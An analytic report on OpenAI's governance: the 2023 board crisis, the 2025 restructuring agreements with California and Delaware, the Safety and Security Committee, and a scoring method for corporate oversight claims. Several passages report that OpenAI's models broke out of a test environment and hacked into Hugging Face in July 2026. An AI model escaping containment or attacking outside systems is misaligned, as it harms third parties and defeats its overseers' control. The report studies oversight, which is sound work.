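Personal conflict probably played some part. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, so he had a personal grievance. But he had been considering Altman's removal since long before Toner's article and had once supported her departure, so loyalty to her does not explain his vote. D'Angelo stayed on the board and continued working with Altman, which makes a bitter feud between them unlikely. Toner's seat was at risk and Altman misled other directors about it,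 so it may be impossible to separate her personal grievance from the complaint about candour.

Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. The jury did not decide whether he was, because the case ended on the time limit for suing. Sutskever's testimony against Altman deserves some extra weight because he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time and was unlikely to profit from harming the company's reputation.

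### What lasted

Some effects of the removal outlasted Altman's return. He came back without a board seat and regained one only in March 2024, after the review. The new board also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff, and created new committees, including one on OpenAI's mission.

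Some of these changes match the old directors' complaints. Those directors had worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest, including Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and a hotline gives staff a better way to reach the board than disappearing emails. But a new board would probably adopt such measures after any public crisis. The terms of 21 November would show whether the departing directors had asked for the review or any of the reforms, or whether Taylor and Summers chose them later.

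The new directors did not clearly strengthen oversight of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on control of highly capable AI, resigned and said management was not going to give the team the resources it had been promised. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team. The events of November may have made this easier by removing directors who would have objected, but there is no direct evidence for that.

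The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, is the most important later change. Its first members included D'Angelo and Seligman, which links it to the crisis and its aftermath. Their membership is weak evidence that the crisis led to the committee, because criticism from departing safety staff could also have produced it. The evidence would be much stronger if board papers from that spring gave the November 2023 failures as the reason for creating it.

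### Power or preparation

One reading of the episode is that a board cannot hold out against investors and staff, whatever powers its charter gives it. The best evidence is that the directors gave way although they had the votes to refuse. Nadella's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, since they could go together and keep working for the same people. The directors' failure to explain their reasons does not seem to fully account for the staff's opposition. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and heard the directors' reasons in full, yet she signed the letter first. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed too.

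The other reading is that the directors lost because they prepared badly. They had not investigated fully, told Microsoft in advance, secured their interim chief executive's support or published any example of what Altman had done. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He was answering OpenAI's lawyer, who wanted that answer, but he was also criticising himself. In their letter, the staff objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and to Murati's replacement two days later. The directors had apparently left employees to guess at the reasons, while Altman could phone them.

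Both explanations are partly right, but the evidence that the board prepared poorly is stronger. Several independent records show it, and it would be true even if a perfect process would also have failed. The claim that no board could have held firm is much harder to establish, because no well-prepared board tried. Murati's and Sutskever's conduct supports that claim less than it first appears to, because both signed the employee letter only after the revolt had begun. The revolt might not have happened if Murati had told the staff that Friday why she had gone to the directors.

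Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- Messages among the three remaining directors on 20 and 21 November. If they gave way because Microsoft might withhold money or computing power, that would support the first reading. If they had concluded that they could not defend their own evidence, that would support the second.
- Dated drafts of the staff letter and its list of signatures. Hundreds of names from before Nadella's offer would suggest anger at an unexplained decision. A surge after it would suggest that the offer did much of the work.
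- Signing rates among employees who already knew of the complaints. If they signed as readily as everyone else, a fuller public statement would probably not have saved the decision.
- A prepared dismissal at a similar company, with a finished inquiry, published reasons and a willing successor. If staff and investors reversed that too, it would be strong evidence for the first reading.

### Grades

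The directors' loss of trust is graded only "likely" as a reason for the removal because the directors are the main source for it, WilmerHale's full report is still private, and nobody has ruled out that the threat to Toner's seat influenced her.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The board changed who ran OpenAI | Shown, for the first four links | Proof that Altman had agreed to leave before 16 November |
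| It did so because the directors no longer trusted Altman to be candid | Likely | The directors' own notes from the weeks before the vote |
| It did so over safety, to stop or slow a dangerous product | Unlikely | A message from before the vote naming the product |
| It did so partly because it could not oversee safety under Altman | Likely | WilmerHale's interviews with the four directors |
| The change of chief executive lasted | Unlikely, since the board reversed it within days | None; Altman still runs the company |
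| The dismissal led to the outside review and a largely new board | Shown | Evidence that OpenAI had planned both beforehand |
| The dismissal led to the Safety and Security Committee | Undetermined | Board papers from 2024 giving the reason for creating it |

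## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

After Altman's dismissal, the next serious challenge to management's plans came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent a year on it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. By October 2025 it had agreed to keep that control and had accepted conditions from both attorneys general. The change is unusually well documented because management published its plan during the reviews, announced a different one in May 2025, and then signed terms that California made public.

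Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business as a for-profit arm of the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Management wanted to replace this arrangement with ordinary shares, which it thought would make raising money easier.

### Three plans

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The campaign Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general urging them to block the restructuring. According to its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

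On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the profit caps. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had agreed not to object.

| | December 2024 proposal | May 2025 announcement | October 2025 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit becomes a minority shareholder | The nonprofit keeps control | The nonprofit alone appoints directors and can remove them |
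| Mission and profit | Directors balance the two | No special rule for safety | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Safety committee | No safety role for the nonprofit | Not settled | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release |
| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversight through the nonprofit | Regular meetings and advance notice as well |
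| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | Not settled | 26%, about $130 billion, with more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold in 15 years |
| Caps on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |

Management got much of what it wanted. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence if OpenAI builds it. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, argued that the final plan largely gave OpenAI what it had sought from the start, and that even OpenAI employees were pleased the nonprofit would stay in control "despite how little had actually changed". That understates the changes to control and safety but is fair about the money.

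The nonprofit's stake grew from $30 billion to $130 billion partly because OpenAI's valuation rose steeply over the same months. The earlier figure was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which valuation one uses. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, the same share would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion. The larger percentage therefore added at least $34 billion, and the rest of the increase came from the higher valuation.

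### The two offices and the May reversal

Both offices were involved before OpenAI changed its mind. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its proposal. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that California Attorney General Bonta had asked the company how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Bonta's own *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described an investigation lasting "a year and a half", which would put its start in spring 2024. That is well before Delaware reacted to the news, so the duration may be imprecise. The earlier reports are enough to pass the hoop test.

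The difference from management's plan is also clear, because OpenAI published the plan. What the offices demanded before May is harder to establish. The Delaware Department of Justice said that, from the start of the review, Jennings had concentrated on keeping the nonprofit in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reported that lawyers for both states argued that the public mission had to survive. Both accounts date from after the October agreements, when the offices had reason to present their part favourably. The Markup's January report describes a question about assets, not a demand that the nonprofit keep control.

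OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence that the attorneys general caused the change. In his May letter to staff, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Inquirer reported that in October Taylor, who chairs both boards, again acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states. Delaware makes a stronger claim, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

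OpenAI needed the consent of both attorneys general and so had good reason to flatter them, which makes its acknowledgements weaker evidence than a private email would be. "Discussions" could also describe anything from a polite exchange of views to a threat to sue. But OpenAI gained little from telling its investors that state officials had reshaped its plan, and nobody on either side has disputed that account.

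Management probably would not have kept nonprofit control on its own. Delaware's review was already open when management proposed ending that control in December, so the prospect of scrutiny alone had not deterred it. Management still seemed unhappy with the old structure after the reversal. Obsolete reported that OpenAI told Bonta in a letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

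### Campaigners, Musk and Microsoft

The "civic leaders" Altman mentioned are a serious complication. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI reversed course less than four weeks later, but it did not accept the group's arguments. Ten days after the reversal, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

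The petitioners and Not For Private Gain both asked the attorneys general to act, since neither group could stop the restructuring itself. If their letters worked by persuading the two offices, they help explain why the attorneys general intervened. They would be a rival explanation for OpenAI's changes only if OpenAI gave way to the publicity. Not For Private Gain's letter of 12 May came a week too late to affect the reversal, though it may have affected the October terms. The campaign had good reason to claim credit for those terms, yet it attributed most of the improvements to the attorneys general's requirements.

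Musk's lawsuit, filed in August 2024, also put pressure on the company, and dropping the plan to separate the nonprofit probably made OpenAI easier to defend. But the case continued until the jury's verdict in May 2026. Musk's offer to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion may have had more influence on the size of the nonprofit's stake, because it made a low price for the charity's assets hard to justify. Delaware had hired Moelis to examine the same question. Without the advisers' valuations, it is unclear how much the attorneys general affected the stake.

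Microsoft could also block the restructuring, and it approved the deal on the same day as the states. In return it received a stake worth about $135 billion and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, while OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other partners. None of these terms required a nonprofit to be in charge. But Microsoft's negotiations could explain why the deal took until October, so the dates alone don't show that the attorneys general caused the delay.

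The October terms give better evidence of who asked for them. They include meetings with California's lawyers, advance notice to their office and a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Neither Musk nor Microsoft had any reason to ask for these. The text also links the terms to the outcome, because California agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's commitments, and Delaware made its decision conditional on the commitments it received.

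The claim that the attorneys general made OpenAI accept the October terms is therefore graded "shown", at least for the first four links. The claim that they caused the May reversal is graded "likely". A letter dated before 5 May in which either office insisted on nonprofit control would probably raise the second grade.

### The September 2025 warning

Between the reversal and the final agreements, the two offices also pressed OpenAI about ChatGPT, which was already on sale. On 5 September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable". According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they added that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this. With this argument, they extended their role from overseeing what a charity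 owns to overseeing how its subsidiary's product behaves.

Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and steps the company had taken, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). On 27 October, the day OpenAI signed the California agreement, it announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. Obsolete inferred that these measures helped persuade the two offices.

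The evidence does not settle whether the attorneys general changed ChatGPT. The order of events is consistent with the letter having prompted the changes, but a family had already sued over a teenager's suicide and the press had covered the case widely, so OpenAI had good reason to make them anyway. The relevant term in the memorandum commits OpenAI only to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers and others, and does not identify any new safeguard that the offices demanded.

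The letter may have done more to shape the October rules on safety decisions, which were not in the May announcement. Drafts of the agreement from before and after 5 September would show whether those rules were already under discussion.

### What OpenAI signed

A senior lawyer from Bonta's office and OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Delaware obtained very similar commitments. Both agreements confirm the Foundation's power over the business's directors, the rule that only the mission counts on safety and security, and the safety committee's right to halt a release. The other main details are:

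- Removing directors: the Foundation's power is not exclusive. Under the business's charter, two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.
- The Safety and Security Committee: a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and California must receive a copy.
- Separate directors: within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.
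- Notice: the Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the business, a new mission, weaker rights for its own shares or a move out of the state. The state can hire experts to examine these proposals at the Foundation's expense.
- Meetings and reports: members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the business's senior leaders quarterly. The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

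OpenAI's board had set out the committee's powers in a written consent in September 2024, and the memorandum describes them as authority that the committee "has and will continue to have". Management's December 2024 plan gave the nonprofit no role in safety and would probably have ended that authority. The two attorneys general preserved it, an effect that a comparison of the committee before and after the restructuring would miss.

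In return, California agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI gave it was accurate and complete. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta's office reserved its other legal rights, which became important a year later.

### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Critics say the Foundation controls the business only on paper. In October 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors favour the business, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless". It also worried that promising the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold would reward speed when caution might serve the public better.

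Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* makes the broader objection that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company at least since November 2023. The reversal of Altman's dismissal that month is reasonable evidence for this, because the old nonprofit board had fuller legal control than the Foundation has now and still could not enforce its most important decision.

The definition of an independent director is also loose. Most of the business's directors must be independent, but the business's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain (2026) later counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six were chief executives of companies that buy OpenAI's products.

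The reply is that the states can enforce the terms. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general continuing legal authority over them. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the states could in principle sue its members. Before October 2025 the states would have had to rely on general duties, but now they can also cite numbered promises.

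This is good evidence that the control has legal substance, but weaker evidence that anyone will use it, since an attorney general has to discover a breach before enforcing anything. Neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the 2024 consent that defines its authority is public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

The attorneys general must also be willing to fight a major employer. Obsolete noted that both are elected, and that OpenAI executives had privately discussed possibly leaving California if the restructuring failed. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. OpenAI's promise about its headquarters suggests that the state cared whether the company stayed.

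As a share sale approached, the Economic Security Project published a call from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, for Bonta to revisit the agreement. The dispute would be easier to settle if a term of the agreement had forced OpenAI to do something it would otherwise have avoided. The requirement for a second separate director comes closest to doing that.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

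OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to comply. In July it added two directors, Vélez and Vince, to both boards. Early in September Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had still not appointed the second separate director. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the safety committee, with only an observer's seat on the business's board.

Delaware's agreement requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the business's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that requirement. California's agreement instead requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, one of those directors should have left the business's board. If it means anyone who was a director when the year ran out, Christiano qualifies. The second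 reading seems more natural, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment by critics, accepts that he meets the minimum. But because OpenAI added a new director instead of taking an existing one off the business's board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment built on commitments it had made during the reviews by the attorneys general. OpenAI's earlier choices are better evidence than this statement, because they were not made to please anyone. By August 2026 it had put every Foundation director on both boards except Kolter, whom the agreements barred from the business's board. Without the requirement, a new director would probably have joined both boards too.

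Christiano might have stayed off the for-profit company's board even without the agreements. He is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters, and a voting seat on the company's board could have created a more serious conflict of interest. The claim that the agreements created a second separate seat is "likely". Minutes from the Foundation's search for a director would nearly settle it if they recorded that the seat had to be separate.

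The agreements did not require OpenAI to choose a prominent safety researcher such as Christiano. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism because in July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as a public relations move. The early September date does not favor either explanation, since it is equally consistent with an October deadline and a July scandal. Whether the attorneys general influenced the choice of Christiano is undetermined.

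### A year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially unmet, including the rule that only the mission counts on safety matters, and rated one as partly met. It could not yet judge the remaining three, among them the annual public report, which was due within weeks. The signed terms therefore seem to have lasted on paper, but outsiders cannot see much of the conduct they govern. No outsider knows, for example, whether the meetings between the state's lawyers and OpenAI's executives take place, or what they discuss there.

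The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he said the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay of models on two occasions. This was sworn testimony from the person most likely to know, but it does not show that the attorneys general made a difference. The committee already had the power before October 2025, and the quoted answer gives no dates, so both requests may predate the agreements.

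The same assessment argued that the commitments covered OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. The agreements give the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development naturally includes how staff test and supervise a model that nobody outside the company has used. Only the mission would then count in decisions about whether to monitor the tests or when to restart them after a failure.

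This is a persuasive reading of the wording, but it is less clear that anyone broke the rule, because staff can misjudge a risk without putting profit first. Not For Private Gain conceded that it did not know whether the committee had learned of the earlier warning signs. If the committee had not, the fault might lie with the people who should have informed it, and the first of the five links would be missing.

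### The states return

Both offices responded to the incident. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that California opened an investigation in September 2026 and then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported in early November that Delaware had served one too. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that he wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from practices he considers dangerous. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that he also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations.

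The legal grounds on the first page of the lawsuit suggest that it did not result from the 2025 memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. Bonta could have sued under both laws without the memorandum. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes, but that is also an obvious place to sue a company based in San Francisco.

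States that had no part in the restructuring reacted similarly. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a letter from 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General issued his own subpoena later that month. California would therefore quite possibly have investigated OpenAI regardless of what the company signed in 2025. It is undetermined whether the agreements contributed to the lawsuit, but a paragraph in the complaint alleging a breach of the memorandum would be strong evidence that they did.

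The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business. This fits the theory that the charity must answer for the company it controls, though plaintiffs often sue a parent organisation anyway.

The suit has not yet changed a decision. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. It published its main technical report on the incident on 26 August, before California opened its investigation, so the report cannot have been a response to the investigation. To judge whether later steps were responses, a researcher would have to compare the company's security plans from before and after each subpoena.

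If the lawsuit reaches discovery, Bonta's lawyers can demand the safety committee's minutes and any warnings staff sent it before July. Those records could show whether the committee took part in the decisions that the 2025 terms placed under its oversight, unless the parties settle first or a judge seals the records.

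## Judging company statements that an oversight body reviewed a release

Company announcements about safety committees are much easier to find than court exhibits, but most are weak evidence, like the press release in the earlier worked example. A company would say its committee "reviewed" a model whether or not the review changed anything.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it has no consequences for the speaker, whether or not it is true. A statement is more informative if making it falsely would hurt the speaker. A lie in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, and employees would quickly notice a false claim that the company had stopped their work.

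Evidence that a company took a safety measure doesn't show that an oversight body asked for it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used. These measures were expensive, and many employees would have known if the company had invented them, so the announcement is good evidence that the pause happened. But OpenAI didn't attribute the pause to any committee or board, so the announcement is no evidence that one asked for it.

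### Seven questions

A researcher can score a statement by looking for answers to seven questions, with one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one:

1. Which body was it, and who sat on it at the time?
2. When did it meet, and was that before management decided?
3. What material did the members see?
4. What did management ask them to do: approve, advise or take note?
5. Did anyone disagree?
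6. What changed as a result?
7. Who could contradict the statement, and are they free to do so?

The total measures how much of the statement a researcher could check, so a high score does not mean the body mattered. A statement that identifies no body is useless for tracing an intervention, whatever else it contains. A statement that includes neither a disagreement nor a change cannot raise a claim above "undetermined", because an intervention requires both.

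A detailed statement can be strong evidence. Suppose a company writes that on 4 March its committee saw the results of hacking tests, refused to approve the release without outside testing, and so delayed it by three weeks. Few companies would publish this even if it were true, and hardly any would make it up, so the probability of seeing the statement might be 0.1 if the committee did delay the release and 0.005 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 20, which would raise the probability that the committee delayed the release from 0.2 to 0.83. If the company published no such statement, the probability would fall only to 0.18, because most companies whose committees had delayed a release would also have published nothing.

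### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the company's chief executive. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness, so six of the nine members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's membership might draw scrutiny because Jan Leike had just resigned with a public complaint about the company's priorities.

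On 16 September OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter replacing Taylor as chair. OpenAI did not mention that Altman was leaving the committee. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that the company seemed to have removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

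In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the company's criteria for judging the "fitness for launch" of its o1 model and the results of o1's safety evaluations. This is fairly clear about what material the committee reviewed. But the announcement gave no date for the review, and OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days earlier, on 12 September. A reader cannot tell whether the committee saw the results before the launch, which is the hoop test for any claim that it influenced the release.

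It is also unclear which committee reviewed o1. OpenAI described the independent committee, and its authority to delay a release, in the future tense, so the reviewers may have included Altman and five of his employees, with power only to recommend. The statement scores two points out of seven: one for the material, half a point for the body, and half a point because the directors could contradict it, although they keep the committee's proceedings confidential.

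OpenAI's later descriptions of the committee's power differ. In September 2024 the committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board". In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had authority to delay a release, but did not mention the full board. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, gave company leaders the power to approve or reject safety recommendations while the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". By September 2026 journalists were crediting the committee with the final decision on releases. The word "oversight" covers all of these arrangements, so it is poor evidence of what the committee did in a given case.

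### Four more statements

After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) almost the same sentence on 24 July, so the two count as one statement. The statement concerns an investigation rather than a release, but the same questions apply. OpenAI named the committee and made clear that its oversight was under way, but did not disclose what the committee had seen, what it was supposed to decide, or whether it had changed the investigation.

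OpenAI later said it had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. All three could have contradicted OpenAI about what its models did, but their job was not to assess the committee. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warnings before the attack. The analysis therefore mostly left out the weeks in which directors might have learned of the problem and stepped in.

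OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it strengthened its protections. It listed the tests OpenAI had run and the standard it had applied, which was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The account is detailed, but it does not mention a committee. OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the standard was met.

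Anthropic's statement comes from its October 2026 share filing. As Sharma summarises it, a staff team analyses before each model's release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and these assessments may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee safety and security. The filing identifies the committee, but the description does not establish whether the committee sees the staff team's analysis before a launch. Nor does the word "may" establish that an assessment has ever led to a delay.

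The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires internal councils to review and approve a plan for dealing with the risk when a model reaches a warning threshold for dangerous abilities. This is unusually clear about what the councils review and what they must decide. But the framework names three councils only as examples, joined by "and/or", so nobody could say afterwards which one should have acted. The councils are also internal to the company, so they are not governance bodies. And the framework only sets out what should happen, so it leaves open whether any council has ever met to consider such a plan.

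| Statement | Body | Date | Material | Question | Disagreement | Change | Who could contradict it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on o1, 2024 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face review, 2026 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| OpenAI on Astra, 2026 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| Anthropic's share filing, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
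| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Astra statement has the highest total, but it can't be used to trace a committee's influence because it doesn't identify the oversight body. None of the five statements includes a disagreement, so all of them would read the same if the oversight bodies had agreed with management every time.

### What Kolter has said

Outside a courtroom, Kolter's fullest public account of the work of the committee he chairs is his November 2025 interview with O'Brien. He said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He also said its remit ranges from models that could help people design biological weapons to the effects of chatbots on mental health.

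Kolter's refusal to say whether the committee had ever halted a release is almost useless as evidence either way. A chair who had stopped a dangerous model might want people to know, but one who wants to keep the proceedings confidential has to refuse every time. If Kolter answered whenever the truth was "never", a refusal in any later year would reveal that the committee had halted a release.

Kolter later testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice requested a delay. This shows a disagreement that all five company statements omit, since the committee would not have requested a delay if it had agreed with the schedule. If the requests came before the November 2025 interview, Kolter passed up a chance to make his committee look effective, which suggests that he took the confidentiality seriously. If they came afterwards, he had no requests to report at the time. A researcher would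 need the dates of the requests to know which.

The interview is more useful for predicting what the committee's minutes should contain. Kolter said the security of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, would be a concern in the coming months and years. He gave the example of an agent that reads malicious text on the internet and accidentally leaks data. Minutes from the first half of 2026 should therefore show the committee asking how OpenAI contained its agents. The absence of such questions would count against any claim that the committee shaped the company's precautions before the Hugging Face attack.

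Kolter was much quieter after the attack. As of September 2026 he had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. A comment from Kolter would have been more useful than the spokesperson's sentence about oversight, because he knew what the committee had done and would have had to defend his account later.

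### Liability for false statements

Companies face the greatest legal risk when they make a false statement in a securities filing. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contained an untrue statement of a material fact or an omission that made it misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Buyers don't need to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors are also liable unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation.

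Investors misled by a blog post or an interview usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the general federal rule against securities fraud. They must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A stricter rule applies to Anthropic's share filing but not to OpenAI's posts about its committee.

Liability helps only if a statement is precise enough to be false. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. A claim that a committee "helps oversee" safety could be true even if the committee meets only twice a year and has never objected to anything. The threat of a lawsuit may make statements vaguer, since a careful lawyer will cut details that could turn out to be wrong. This may be why the statement with the strictest liability has the lowest score in the table.

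California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. This applies even if no one has bought shares in the company. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. If a framework required a board committee to review each major model and the company falsely claimed that the committee had done so, the state attorney general could sue.

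The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so the law probably wouldn't cover a false claim about a review of a chatbot's effect on lonely users. A lawsuit could still force a company to hand over the minutes, which probably worries it more than the fine.

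### People who could contradict a company

OpenAI often corrects its published test results. For example, the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, shows that within three weeks of launch the company had revised its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Such mistakes tend to come out because outsiders can run many of the tests themselves, but they can't rerun a committee meeting to check a company's statement that an oversight body reviewed a release.

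Outside assessors help with part of this problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI has some control over confidential details and timing. Because they evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring, they make it riskier for OpenAI to misreport a safety test, but they would do the same for a committee's decision only if they could also see the committee's papers.

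Employees are better placed to judge these statements, because they prepare the briefings and know whether a launch plan changed afterwards. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members. The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups, warning in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

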